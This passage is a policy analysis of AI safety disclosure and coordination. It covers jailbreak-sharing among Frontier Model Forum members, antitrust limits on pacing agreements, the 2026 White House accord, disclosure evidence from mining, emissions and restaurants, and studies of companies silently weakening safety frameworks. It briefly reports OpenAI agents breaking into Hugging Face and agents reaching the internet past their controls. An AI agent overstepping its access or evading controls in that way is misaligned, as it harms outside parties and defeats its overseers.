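Suppose one member finds a sequence of prompts that gets its model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. The member sends the prompts through the channel, and the other five try them on their own models. Any company whose model answers can train it to refuse or add a filter, perhaps before an attacker finds the same trick. The agreement lets recipients use such warnings for only nine purposes, all related to safety and security, such as evaluating models and fixing vulnerabilities. A sender would struggle to detect a breach, however, because an engineer can't easily forget what they learn about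 a rival's capabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, but it hasn't said how many warnings members shared or identified a flaw that one company fixed because of information from another. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but publishing a yearly count of warnings sent and flaws fixed would not help an attacker.

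The channel's membership is also narrow, and neither xAI nor Hugging Face belongs to it. OpenAI noticed irregular behaviour by its agents in May 2026, two months before they broke into Hugging Face. The agreement covers autonomous behaviour, but because the channel is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI warned the other five companies. Even if it did, Hugging Face would not have received the warning. The Forum plans to bring in other frontier developers and explore sharing with governments, but companies that host models and data also need to hear about agents that might attack them.

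The Forum opposes any rule under which sharing information would trigger a legal duty to report it, because companies would then share less. It also thinks near misses generally belong in voluntary channels. The first position is sound if it means that warning rivals shouldn't create an extra duty for a company, but not if it lets the company avoid a duty it already had. A legislature can avoid both problems by basing the reporting duty on what happened, regardless of whom the company has told. The argument about near misses is weaker, because if only six companies can see a channel, officials can't use it to learn whether the same failure keeps recurring.

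### What state agencies can pass on

California's Office of Emergency Services could spread lessons beyond the Forum's members through the anonymised summaries it must publish each year from 2027. In principle, a company would report its mistake, and every other developer would learn from the summary what to fix.

Removing a company's name may not keep it anonymous. There are only a few large frontier developers, so a detailed description of a model or test would often reveal which one was involved. The office could combine similar incidents and describe the safeguard that failed instead of the product. For example, it could report that agents had reached the internet through a software server that testers assumed was safe. A developer could then check its own servers for that fault without knowing where it had occurred.

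The summary will also be slow to reach other developers. If a developer reports an incident shortly after one edition comes out, its rivals may not read about it for almost a year. A short, anonymous alert within days would be more useful for an urgent flaw, and California could issue such alerts without making the original reports public.

### What competition law allows

Exchanging warnings is legally much easier than agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge many others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

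An agreement to slow AI development could count as a limit on output, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. A good motive might not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Court reasoned that Congress had chosen competition and that an industry couldn't decide for itself that competition was too dangerous.

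The risk under competition law therefore depends on the form of the agreement. Two companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own release dates run much less risk than two that agree to delay their models. Sharing information about a jailbreak is probably safe, because it doesn't limit any company's output, and the Forum has designed its channel to comply with the law. Agreed checkpoints, at which a company must stop until its model passes certain tests, are riskier. A shared cap on the computing power used in training looks most like a restriction on output.

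The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection from antitrust liability. It requires courts to judge them under the rule of reason and can reduce the damages participants face. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial, and it suits agreements to do joint research much better than agreements to limit research.

Amodei's September essay suggested that governments could mediate between companies or waive competition rules. A waiver may be hard to get. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce competition law, and AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that he has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to keep out competitors by raising compliance costs. Even a chairman more open to a waiver could not prevent customers or smaller rivals from suing, so a lasting exemption would have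 to come from Congress.

Ferguson's suspicion has some basis, since a few large companies that agree on a pace could also protect themselves from new entrants. Having legislators set the limit after hearing from those entrants would reduce that risk. It would also avoid most of the Sherman Act problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals.

### The pacing proposal and the White House accord

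Pressure for a direct agreement between developers grew over the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that in late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary. In September, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws went further. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on developers to immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which developers would negotiate together and third parties could verify. Companies would cooperate until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems.

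The one-page letter leaves difficult questions to the companies, including who would verify compliance, what developers would limit, what would trigger the limit, and how to compare progress on safety with progress in capability. The evidence a verifier needs depends on the answers. Checking a cap on training would require records from data centres, while checking a limit on using AI for AI research would require knowing how much of that research the company's models do. The companies have no agreed measure of progress on safety or capability, so each could claim that safety was already ahead.

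The letter also doesn't address competition law, and a request from state legislators doesn't protect companies from a federal statute. Its sponsors present the framework as a stopgap, not a substitute for legislation, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act. That is a fair reason for urgency, but without a verifier, each company would have to guess whether the others were following the framework.

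The White House accord of 29 September asks for less. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It includes no common limit on speed. Each company commits to four layers of control, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
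2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

On the published evidence, AI Central goes too far in dismissing the accord as a promise to do what every signatory already does. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored received no points for involving internal auditors. Some of those companies may have used auditors without mentioning it, but the second and third layers could require real changes at others.

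The accord's weakness is that outsiders can't tell whether a company has made those changes. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can choose its own. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. AI Central adds that the 308-word text sets no deadlines or penalties. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and could use those meetings to choose a common test and publish each company's results.

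Until then, the accord's main legal force may come from laws against deception. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that tells customers it has an independent auditor when it doesn't is making a false claim about its product. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies on the company's public assurances about how it tests its models. By signing the accord, OpenAI and the other companies gave attorneys general more assurances to compare with what the companies actually do.

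## What mandatory disclosure has done in other industries

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and nobody can yet measure whether it has made AI models safer. Governments have required companies to disclose other dangers for much longer. According to a count cited in The American Prospect, the US federal government adopted 133 such policies between 1996 and 2005. Researchers have compared places or companies covered by a few such rules with others that were not, and the results range from fewer injuries to worse care for the sick.

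### From a published fact to a changed decision

In Los Angeles County, restaurants have had to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection since 1998. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, use the grades to explain how publishing a fact can change a business's conduct. Four things have to happen in turn:

1. A diner sees the grade.
2. The diner understands it.
3. The diner acts on it, for example by eating somewhere else.
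4. The owner notices the lost business, connects it with the grade and cleans the kitchen.

*Full Disclosure* describes an "action cycle" in which people use disclosed information to make choices, and the organizations that disclosed it respond to those choices. The cycle can stop at any step. Since 1983, for example, American employers have had to give workers technical data sheets about hazardous chemicals. In one study the book cites, workers understood only about 60% of the information. Even a worker who understood all of it might have had no other job to take and no way to make a manager buy a different chemical.

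Disclosure can also change behaviour at every step of the cycle without achieving the policy's aim. If shoppers read a nutrition label and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the label has changed what they buy but hasn't protected them from heart disease. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish a policy's effects from its effectiveness. A policy is effective only if the discloser's response advances the policy's aim. Much of the evidence on disclosure is about effects.

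### A new audience for old facts

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Later that year, Congress required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The government had posted the same records online since 2000, but on a little-visited website that listed each mine separately, often under the name of a subsidiary. The new rule took information that was almost all already public, totaled it for each company, and put it in front of investors.

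*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compares mines under this rule with mines whose owners weren't registered with the SEC. It estimates the rule's effect using difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the first group after the rule and subtracts the change in the second. This removes the effect of anything that made all mines safer, such as better equipment.

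Relative to the other mines, citations for safety violations per inspection hour fell by 11%, and injuries fell by 13%. The injury count includes only deaths, permanent disabilities and absences of at least a week. The covered mines averaged 1.45 such injuries per 200,000 hours, about a year's work for 100 people. At that rate, a 13% fall means one fewer serious injury a year for roughly every 530 workers.

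The improvement had a price, because coal miners produced 7.1% less per hour. The researchers estimated that labour costs make up about 12.5% of a coal mine's revenue, so the extra cost was

7.1% × 12.5% ≈ 0.9% of revenue

The researchers tested several other possible explanations for the fall. Inspectors might have gone easier on mines whose citations would now reach investors, but minor citations, which companies didn't have to disclose, fell too. Public anger after the explosion might have affected registered companies more than others, but no similar gap opened after a 2006 safety law, which followed an earlier disaster and applied to every mine.

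It is less clear why the rule worked. Pressure from investors may be one reason. Before the rule, share prices didn't react noticeably when the government posted an order about imminent danger at a mine. Once companies also had to announce these orders to investors, prices fell by an average of 0.7% over five days, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. But about three quarters of the companies never had to make such an announcement, and the price result is only weakly significant. Christensen and colleagues also suggest that the rule made senior executives look at their companies' safety records every quarter, because they have to certify financial reports. This explanation seems at least as plausible.

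### When the readers are competitors

Companies also read each other's disclosures. In 2010, more than 6,200 American industrial facilities began measuring their greenhouse gas emissions and reporting them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA didn't publish the figures until January 2012, which let researchers separate the effect of measuring from the effect of publishing.

*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared American facilities with Canadian ones, which had disclosed their emissions since 2004. After the American facilities' emissions data were published, their emissions fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones. Companies' capital spending rose, which suggests that they invested in cleaner equipment. They didn't achieve the reduction simply by producing less or moving production abroad.

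Several patterns suggest that managers were comparing themselves with their peers:

- Facilities that emitted a lot for their level of activity, relative to their peers, made larger cuts afterwards. This held only when Tomar ranked facilities using figures that were public at the time, and not when he used newer figures that managers couldn't yet have seen.
- The spread of emissions within industries shrank by 20% to 31%.
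- Facilities made larger cuts if their owners often looked up other companies' financial filings.
- Cuts were largest where facilities in the same industry had been using different processes, which left them more to learn from each other.

Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. But facilities cut emissions more if their senators favoured climate action, or if they had ties to their House representative through campaign contributions. He concludes that companies were worried about future legislation. On this account, managers could see from the published figures how their facilities compared with others, and the prospect of a new law gave them a reason to cut emissions. Tomar acknowledges that the climate reports the SEC proposed for investors might reduce emissions in other ways.

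Measuring emissions and reporting them privately to the EPA had no significant effect on its own. That is discouraging for California's confidential summaries of internal AI use, unless the officials who read them act on them. This finding is also the weakest in the study, because Tomar had to estimate facilities' emissions for 2008 and 2009, before the programme began.

Comparison with peers doesn't always lead to improvement. The American facilities did improve, coming to share more processes with their cleaner peers and fewer with their dirtier ones. But an AI developer that learns it tests its models for twice as long as its rivals could respond by halving its testing time.

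### The restaurant result that didn't hold up

For years, the most famous evidence for disclosure came from restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades had raised inspection scores by about 5%, made restaurants' revenue depend on their hygiene, and reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have adopted restaurant grades since then. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

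Ho and colleagues designed a grading system for Seattle and wanted to test it in a randomised trial. They found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so erratically that the trial might not detect even a 20% fall. To understand why Los Angeles had seemed so different, they extended its data from five years to 26.

The longer series shows that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history hit Southern California before grading began. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were falling when restaurants posted their first grades in 1998. The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California over a short period, so the apparent benefit of grading could have been the end of the outbreak.

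To check this, Ho and colleagues ran a placebo test, applying the original method to other Southern Californian counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. The method showed nearly identical benefits, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

They also found a flaw in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses, which restaurants don't cause, as a second comparison. The full calculation is:

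effect = (change in foodborne illness − change in other digestive illness) in Los Angeles − the same difference elsewhere

Suppose foodborne illness falls by 30% both in Los Angeles and in the counties next door, while other digestive illness stays the same everywhere (invented figures). Foodborne illness has fallen by the same amount relative to other digestive illness in both places, so the effect of grading is zero. But the original model assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Here, that assumption leaves the neighboring counties' decline out of the calculation, so the whole 30% decline in Los Angeles is attributed to the grades. When Ho and colleagues used Southern California for comparison and added the missing term, the effect disappeared.

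Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a published reply. They still found a pronounced decline relative to central and northern California, but no significant decline relative to the rest of Southern California, which had the same outbreak. The grades might also have made restaurants in neighbouring counties cleaner, for example if chains improved all their branches, and the second comparison would then hide a real benefit. But this can't explain a fall that began in 1994. The 20% figure shouldn't count as evidence that disclosure reduces illness.

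The evidence for the earlier steps of the cycle is stronger. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. *Digitizing Disclosure* tested what happened when the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores. Purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others, and by a further 9% when Yelp added a prominent warning. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one. So diners respond to hygiene scores and owners respond to diners, but this doesn't establish that fewer people fall ill.

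Daniel Ho later served as a senior adviser on the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which recommended more transparency for AI.

### Better figures without better outcomes

A business under pressure to improve a published number can sometimes do so without improving anything else. Heart surgery is the best-known example. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations. Suppose a surgeon has 80 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and 20 very sick ones, each with a 10% risk (invented figures). The surgeon can expect this death rate:

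(80 × 2% + 20 × 10%) ÷ 100 = 3.6%

The surgeon can cut the published rate to 2% without operating any better by turning away the 20 sickest patients. States try to prevent this by adjusting the figures for how ill the patients are, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see dangers that the adjustment misses.

David Dranove and colleagues studied this in 2003 by comparing national records of elderly patients in the two states with those in the rest of the country. They found that the report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but also led doctors and hospitals to avoid the sickest people. On balance, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the very ill. Ho and colleagues cite the study for its conclusion that the report cards reduced social welfare.

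Thresholds create a similar temptation. Christensen and colleagues note that restaurant inspectors gave more scores just above a grade boundary once they knew the grades would be public. Fung and colleagues describe research showing the same pattern in quarterly earnings. Companies often reported zero or slightly positive results but almost never small losses, because investors react badly to even a trivial loss. AI developers may face this temptation too, because they set the test score that would signal a dangerous ability and run the test themselves.

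Companies that produce their own figures may not need to change their conduct. Since the late 1980s, the Toxics Release Inventory has required American factories to report the pounds of listed chemicals they release. Tomar notes that earlier researchers credited it with a dramatic decline in toxic emissions. It is hard to tell how much of that decline was real, because many factories had never added up their releases before and there is no good record of their earlier emissions.

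Fung and colleagues point to two weaknesses in the figures. The law lets companies choose among several ways of estimating their releases, and some sudden drops came from a change of method and didn't necessarily reflect less pollution. When they wrote, the government had no systematic way to audit the reports. A company could face a $25,000 penalty for failing to report but had less reason to worry about reporting inaccurately.

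Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton checked the inventory against government air monitors in 2006. They found that large drops in reported emissions didn't always come with similar drops in the concentrations the monitors measured.

Weight is also a poor measure of danger. A factory that replaces 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 200 pounds of a far more poisonous one has cut its reported releases by 80% and may have put its neighbours at greater risk.

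Some of this doubt applies to Tomar's result, since facilities certify their own greenhouse gas reports too. Publication gave them a reason to report low figures as well as a reason to emit less. The EPA runs automatic checks and can impose penalties of up to $37,500 a day, but when Tomar wrote, it had never taken enforcement action under the programme. The rise in capital spending suggests at least some of the 7.9% reduction was real. The mining figures are more reliable, because government inspectors write the citations and a company that hides a serious injury risks criminal penalties.

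### Conditions for success

The mining and greenhouse gas rules have the most credible results of those described here. The table compares them with SB 53 on four conditions that seem to matter.

| Condition | Mine safety | Greenhouse gases | Frontier AI under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable outcome | Citations and injuries | Tonnes of gas | No common measure of catastrophic risk |
| Comparable reports | Same kinds of violation at every mine | Set methods, with figures for each gas and often each process | Each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds |
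| An audience with power | Investors, and executives who certify the reports | Other companies' managers, with legislators in the background | The attorney general, rivals and customers, few of whom can judge the tests |
| A check on accuracy | Inspectors visit at least two or four times a year, depending on the mine | Automatic checks on reports that companies certify themselves | No required outside test |

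Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee success. In Los Angeles, government inspectors held every restaurant to the same inspection and gave it a simple grade, and customers could eat elsewhere. Researchers still can't show that the grades reduced illness. One possible reason is that each grade combines about a hundred criteria, from food temperature to rodent droppings, and may track the risk of salmonella only loosely. The published measure also has to track the harm, and AI has the same problem. Developers can easily publish a model's score on a virology test, but nobody knows how closely that score corresponds to the chance that someone uses the model to cause an epidemic.

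People who lack the power to act on disclosed information can sometimes find an ally that has it. Since 1975, US banks have had to disclose where they make mortgage loans, and they later also had to report borrowers' race and income. Few borrowers would have studied this data, but Fung and colleagues describe how community groups, economists and bank regulators used it to document racial discrimination, and how advocacy groups then negotiated with individual banks to improve their lending. The Midas Project examines AI developers' documents in a similar way, though it has to persuade the attorney general to act on what it finds.

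Fung and colleagues advise against simple ratings when the underlying knowledge is changing quickly or experts disagree about it, which is a reason not to give AI models letter grades. They cite the failure of the colour-coded scale that the US government once used for terrorist threats. People couldn't tell from the colours what the danger was or where, and the official advice was little more than to stay alert. Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" alignment risk would leave most readers in the same position. Detailed results are harder to read, but outside experts can at least challenge them.

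### Rare harms and few companies

Researchers could detect an effect in mining because injuries happen often, but mining disasters are too rare for researchers to tell whether disclosure prevented any. Christensen and colleagues cite a count of only five between 2000 and 2014. The 13% fall is in total injuries, which a company can reduce without making an explosion less likely. Restaurants pose the same problem on a smaller scale. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues explain that a few outbreaks cause the vast majority of foodborne hospital admissions, so even a well-designed study can miss a substantial benefit.

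The problem is much worse for AI catastrophes. Suppose the chance of one is 1% a year without disclosure and 0.5% with it (invented figures). The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is

Without disclosure: 0.99^10 ≈ 90%

With disclosure: 0.995^10 ≈ 95%

Disclosure would have halved the risk in this example, but ten years without a disaster would be almost equally likely with or without it. Anyone who wants to know whether AI disclosure works will have to measure something more frequent, such as how often agents get past their controls or how long staff take to respond to an alert. As in mining, they still wouldn't know whether fewer everyday failures mean fewer disasters.

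The small number of companies also makes the law's effect hard to measure. Christensen and colleagues had citation records for more than 2,700 mines under the rule and 23,000 outside it, while CSIS could identify only three models above California's computing threshold in May 2026. Researchers found suspicious clusters in company profits, but three models are too few to reveal a cluster of test scores just below a danger threshold. There is also no good comparison group, because SB 53 covers all the large American developers, and the companies it leaves out are smaller or work in countries that differ in many other ways. If developers' practices improved during 2026, the Hugging Face intrusion could explain the improvement as easily as the law could.

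The effects are also unlikely to be as large for AI developers. Mine owners gave up about 0.9% of revenue for safer mines, and they could keep selling coal while they improved them. An AI developer that delays a release can lose far more, so the same publicity should produce a smaller response.

Disclosures are easier to check when few companies make them. The EPA relies on automatic checks partly because thousands of facilities send it reports. A state with a handful of frontier developers could have experts read every report in full and visit every company, as inspectors already do at mines. California would first have to hire those experts and give them the right to see the developers' records.

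## What AI developers have done under disclosure pressure

A developer under pressure to be open can publish more, keep more of its published promises, or run its models more safely, and it can do one of these without the others. A company might publish a security policy and ignore it, or follow the policy and still lose its model weights to an attacker it hadn't anticipated. Researchers have measured in some detail how much companies publish, but only roughly how well they keep their promises. The evidence of safer operation is mostly individual decisions, such as OpenAI's choice in September 2026 to shelve a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

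### Three years of transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators include whether a company discloses how much computing power it used to train its main model and whether it tested the model for risks before release. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2025 average of 40.69, given as 40 in its summary. No 2026 edition appears to have come out yet.

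These averages aren't directly comparable across years because the researchers changed how they collected the data in 2024 and what they asked in 2025. Taken at face value, the averages suggest that companies became much more open in one year and then lost most of that gain.

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information about ten companies. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports on them, and 14 did. A company could now earn a point by publishing something it had never published before. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, and three of the smaller developers earned about half their points this way. Some of the information was substantial, such as the number of computing operations used in training. In other cases a company only had to state that it used no human labour to create training data.

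Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 index, nine were unchanged, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging older ones. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team made several indicators stricter so that disclosures would be useful. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made the test easier, such as asking about a company's five largest data sources instead of all of them.

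Participation also fell. The researchers approached 23 companies in 2025, but only seven wrote their own reports, half as many as the year before. One company declined because it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another because its team was too busy. The researchers compiled reports on six more companies from public sources, and these scored about half as high as the reports companies wrote themselves.

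Part of that gap comes from the method, because an outsider can't find an organisation chart that a company has never published. But the companies that didn't write reports may also be more secretive. On six indicators where any qualifying information must already be public, such as whether anyone can download the model's weights, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for companies that wrote their own reports.

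The set of companies changes between editions too, but the index has covered five large developers every year.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 38 | 50 | 38 |

The companies' average score was the same in 2025 as in 2023, although Amazon gained 27 points and Meta lost 23. A score of 38 in 2025 could represent more disclosure than the same score in 2023, because many of the indicators were stricter, but nobody can calculate how much more.

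Some of the decline was real, since Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped giving information they gave a year earlier. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs, a smaller Israeli developer, disclosed that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (units of text) but didn't disclose the size of the next model's training data. Meta reported the type and number of chips it used, but later gave only the type and the total hours of use.

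Companies also became better at explaining why they wouldn't answer. Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, including that disclosing its computing totals could help competitors reconstruct its methods.

### Asking again raises the score

The strongest evidence that pressure makes companies publish more comes from within the 2025 edition. The researchers sent all 13 companies their provisional scores and invited them to respond. Companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. The average score rose by 9.71 points, from about 31 to about 41, within a few months.

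The companies and indicators were the same before and after, which removes most of the problems with comparing different years. Some of the rise still came from companies pointing out information the researchers had missed, and a small part from the researchers applying their criteria more consistently. But companies do seem to disclose more when someone asks them a specific question and is about to publish the answer. This supports the case for standard reporting forms, since SB 53 lets developers decide what to include in their summaries.

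A higher score doesn't mean that a company has disclosed more about catastrophic risk, because many indicators concern other matters, such as water use, data workers' pay and business customers. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, with a model that it estimated cost only $10 million to build. OpenAI scored only 35 overall, but it earned 60% of the points for disclosing risks and 80% of those for disclosing safeguards built into the model. xAI earned none in either category.

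Companies disclosed more about their models' abilities than about the models' risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results alongside the model. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Strong results on ability tests help sell a model, while evidence of risk may discourage customers or help someone sue.

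The index can't show what the new laws have achieved, because the team finished the 2025 edition before SB 53 took effect and before the European Commission could fine developers. Wan and colleagues believe the EU Code had little effect on the scores. Companies that signed it scored 11.2 points more on average than those that hadn't, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign. Mistral signed and still fell from 55 points to 18, partly because it didn't write its own report that year. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, also helped write the Code and the California report that preceded SB 53, so the team isn't a detached judge of whether governments should require more disclosure.

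*Silent Updates* (2026), a more recent scorecard, rates nine developers on what they disclose about their models after release. The average score was 44.4%, with OpenAI highest and Meta lowest. The companies were scored only once, in August 2026, so the results can't show whether disclosure improved after SB 53 took effect. A company's ranking also depends heavily on the questions, since six companies scored higher than OpenAI on the broader index in 2025.

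### Did companies keep their White House promises?

Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the 16 companies kept their promises.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on wording from the original text. They split the commitment to protect model weights, for example, into three parts: having cybersecurity practices for the weights, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

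The average score was about 52%. OpenAI scored 83%, while Apple, which had joined much later than the others, scored 13%. The worst result was on the security of model weights. With three indicators for each of 16 companies, there were 48 points available, and companies earned eight:

8 ÷ 48 ≈ 17%

Eleven companies earned none of these points. Anthropic was the only one that published evidence of an insider-threat programme.

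The researchers counted a promise as kept only if they found a company document that demonstrated it, so these scores don't show that companies broke 48% of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was specifically about public reporting. A company could protect its weights very well and score zero on security because it kept its methods secret from thieves. It might also have shared evidence confidentially with the government, or published it somewhere the researchers didn't look.

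Some evidence suggests that companies had security practices they weren't reporting. When Wan and colleagues asked about protection of model weights for the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point. The researchers attribute the better result partly to new disclosures that companies made for the index. The two studies covered different companies and used different criteria, and some companies may have improved their security in between. But even Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information, described these measures.

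The White House scores are too generous in other ways. Companies earned 92% of the points for marking AI-generated audio and images, often because they made no models that produced either. Without those four indicators, the overall average falls to about 46%. Some promises were also so vague that almost any relevant activity would satisfy them. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse.

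The scores also do not show that the commitments changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models in early 2023 earned the same point as one that began testing because of its promise. The original signatories scored higher than those that joined in September 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments better fitted the original signatories' existing business practices. They recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

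### Promises that change between versions

Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether outsiders would notice such changes. He collected the available public versions of safety frameworks from the twelve developers that had published one after the Seoul summit, along with anything each developer had published about its revisions, such as a list of changes or an announcement.

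Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, tracing 710 commitments in all. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would happen as a result. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

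| Result | What changed | What the company's explanation included |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models | The old and new wording |
| Partly announced | Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | A statement that it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Silent | OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a weaker clause on outside evaluation | No mention in a list of twelve changes |

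xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, so Zhu calculated the rates from the other eight. These contained 392 material changes, of which 134 were partly announced and 118 were silent. On his strict test, a change counts as silent unless the company made both the change and its direction clear:

(134 + 118) ÷ 392 ≈ 64%

The lenient test counts only changes that the company didn't mention at all, even in general terms:

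118 ÷ 392 ≈ 30%

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had 86 material changes. The company clearly announced 28, partly announced 31 and left out 27, so the strict rate was

(31 + 27) ÷ 86 ≈ 67%

and the lenient rate was 31%. Anthropic's explanation ran to about 14,000 words and discussed at length why it was dropping its pledge to pause. But it didn't mention that the company had also dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards. Nor did it explain that commitments on security audits had moved into the separate compliance document. That move could make them easier for California to enforce, although the new wording is less detailed.

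A redline, which marks every deletion and insertion, would have let readers find all 86 changes. Anthropic has published redlines for five other revisions, but not for this one, which is its largest. Zhu checked the next revision and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the company's written summaries left two unclear. Redlines take little effort to produce, though readers still have to work out which edits matter and whether they weaken the promise.

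### Were the promises getting weaker?

Zhu found that 75% of the changes he traced from an earlier version had weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That figure may make the changes look worse than they were, because it leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. Including them lowers the share to about 48% of all material changes. New commitments don't necessarily make up for lost ones, since a company could drop a firm commitment to halt development and add several minor ones about paperwork. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it had become stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% figure falls to 70%.

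Companies announced strengthened commitments more clearly than weakened ones. On the strict test, they were silent about 70% of the commitments they weakened and 52% of those they strengthened. On the lenient test, the figures were about 33% and 30%, too close to establish a difference. So companies were not much more likely to omit a weakening altogether, but they more often mentioned the general area of a change without making clear that the promise had become weaker. Zhu doesn't infer that they were trying to mislead anyone, because the staff who write these explanations may focus on the new measures they are proud of.

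A weaker promise can be better than the original, for instance if the original relied on a test that no longer worked. But an auditor who checks only the current version will miss any weakening. If a company promised monthly tests, changed this to yearly tests and then ran one test a year, the auditor would find that it had kept its promise.

### Before and after SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. Zhu's figures show no improvement in how clearly companies explained changes after that date. The strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards.

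The increase doesn't show that the law made companies less open. Eight revisions are too few to rule out chance, and the two groups contain different companies. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

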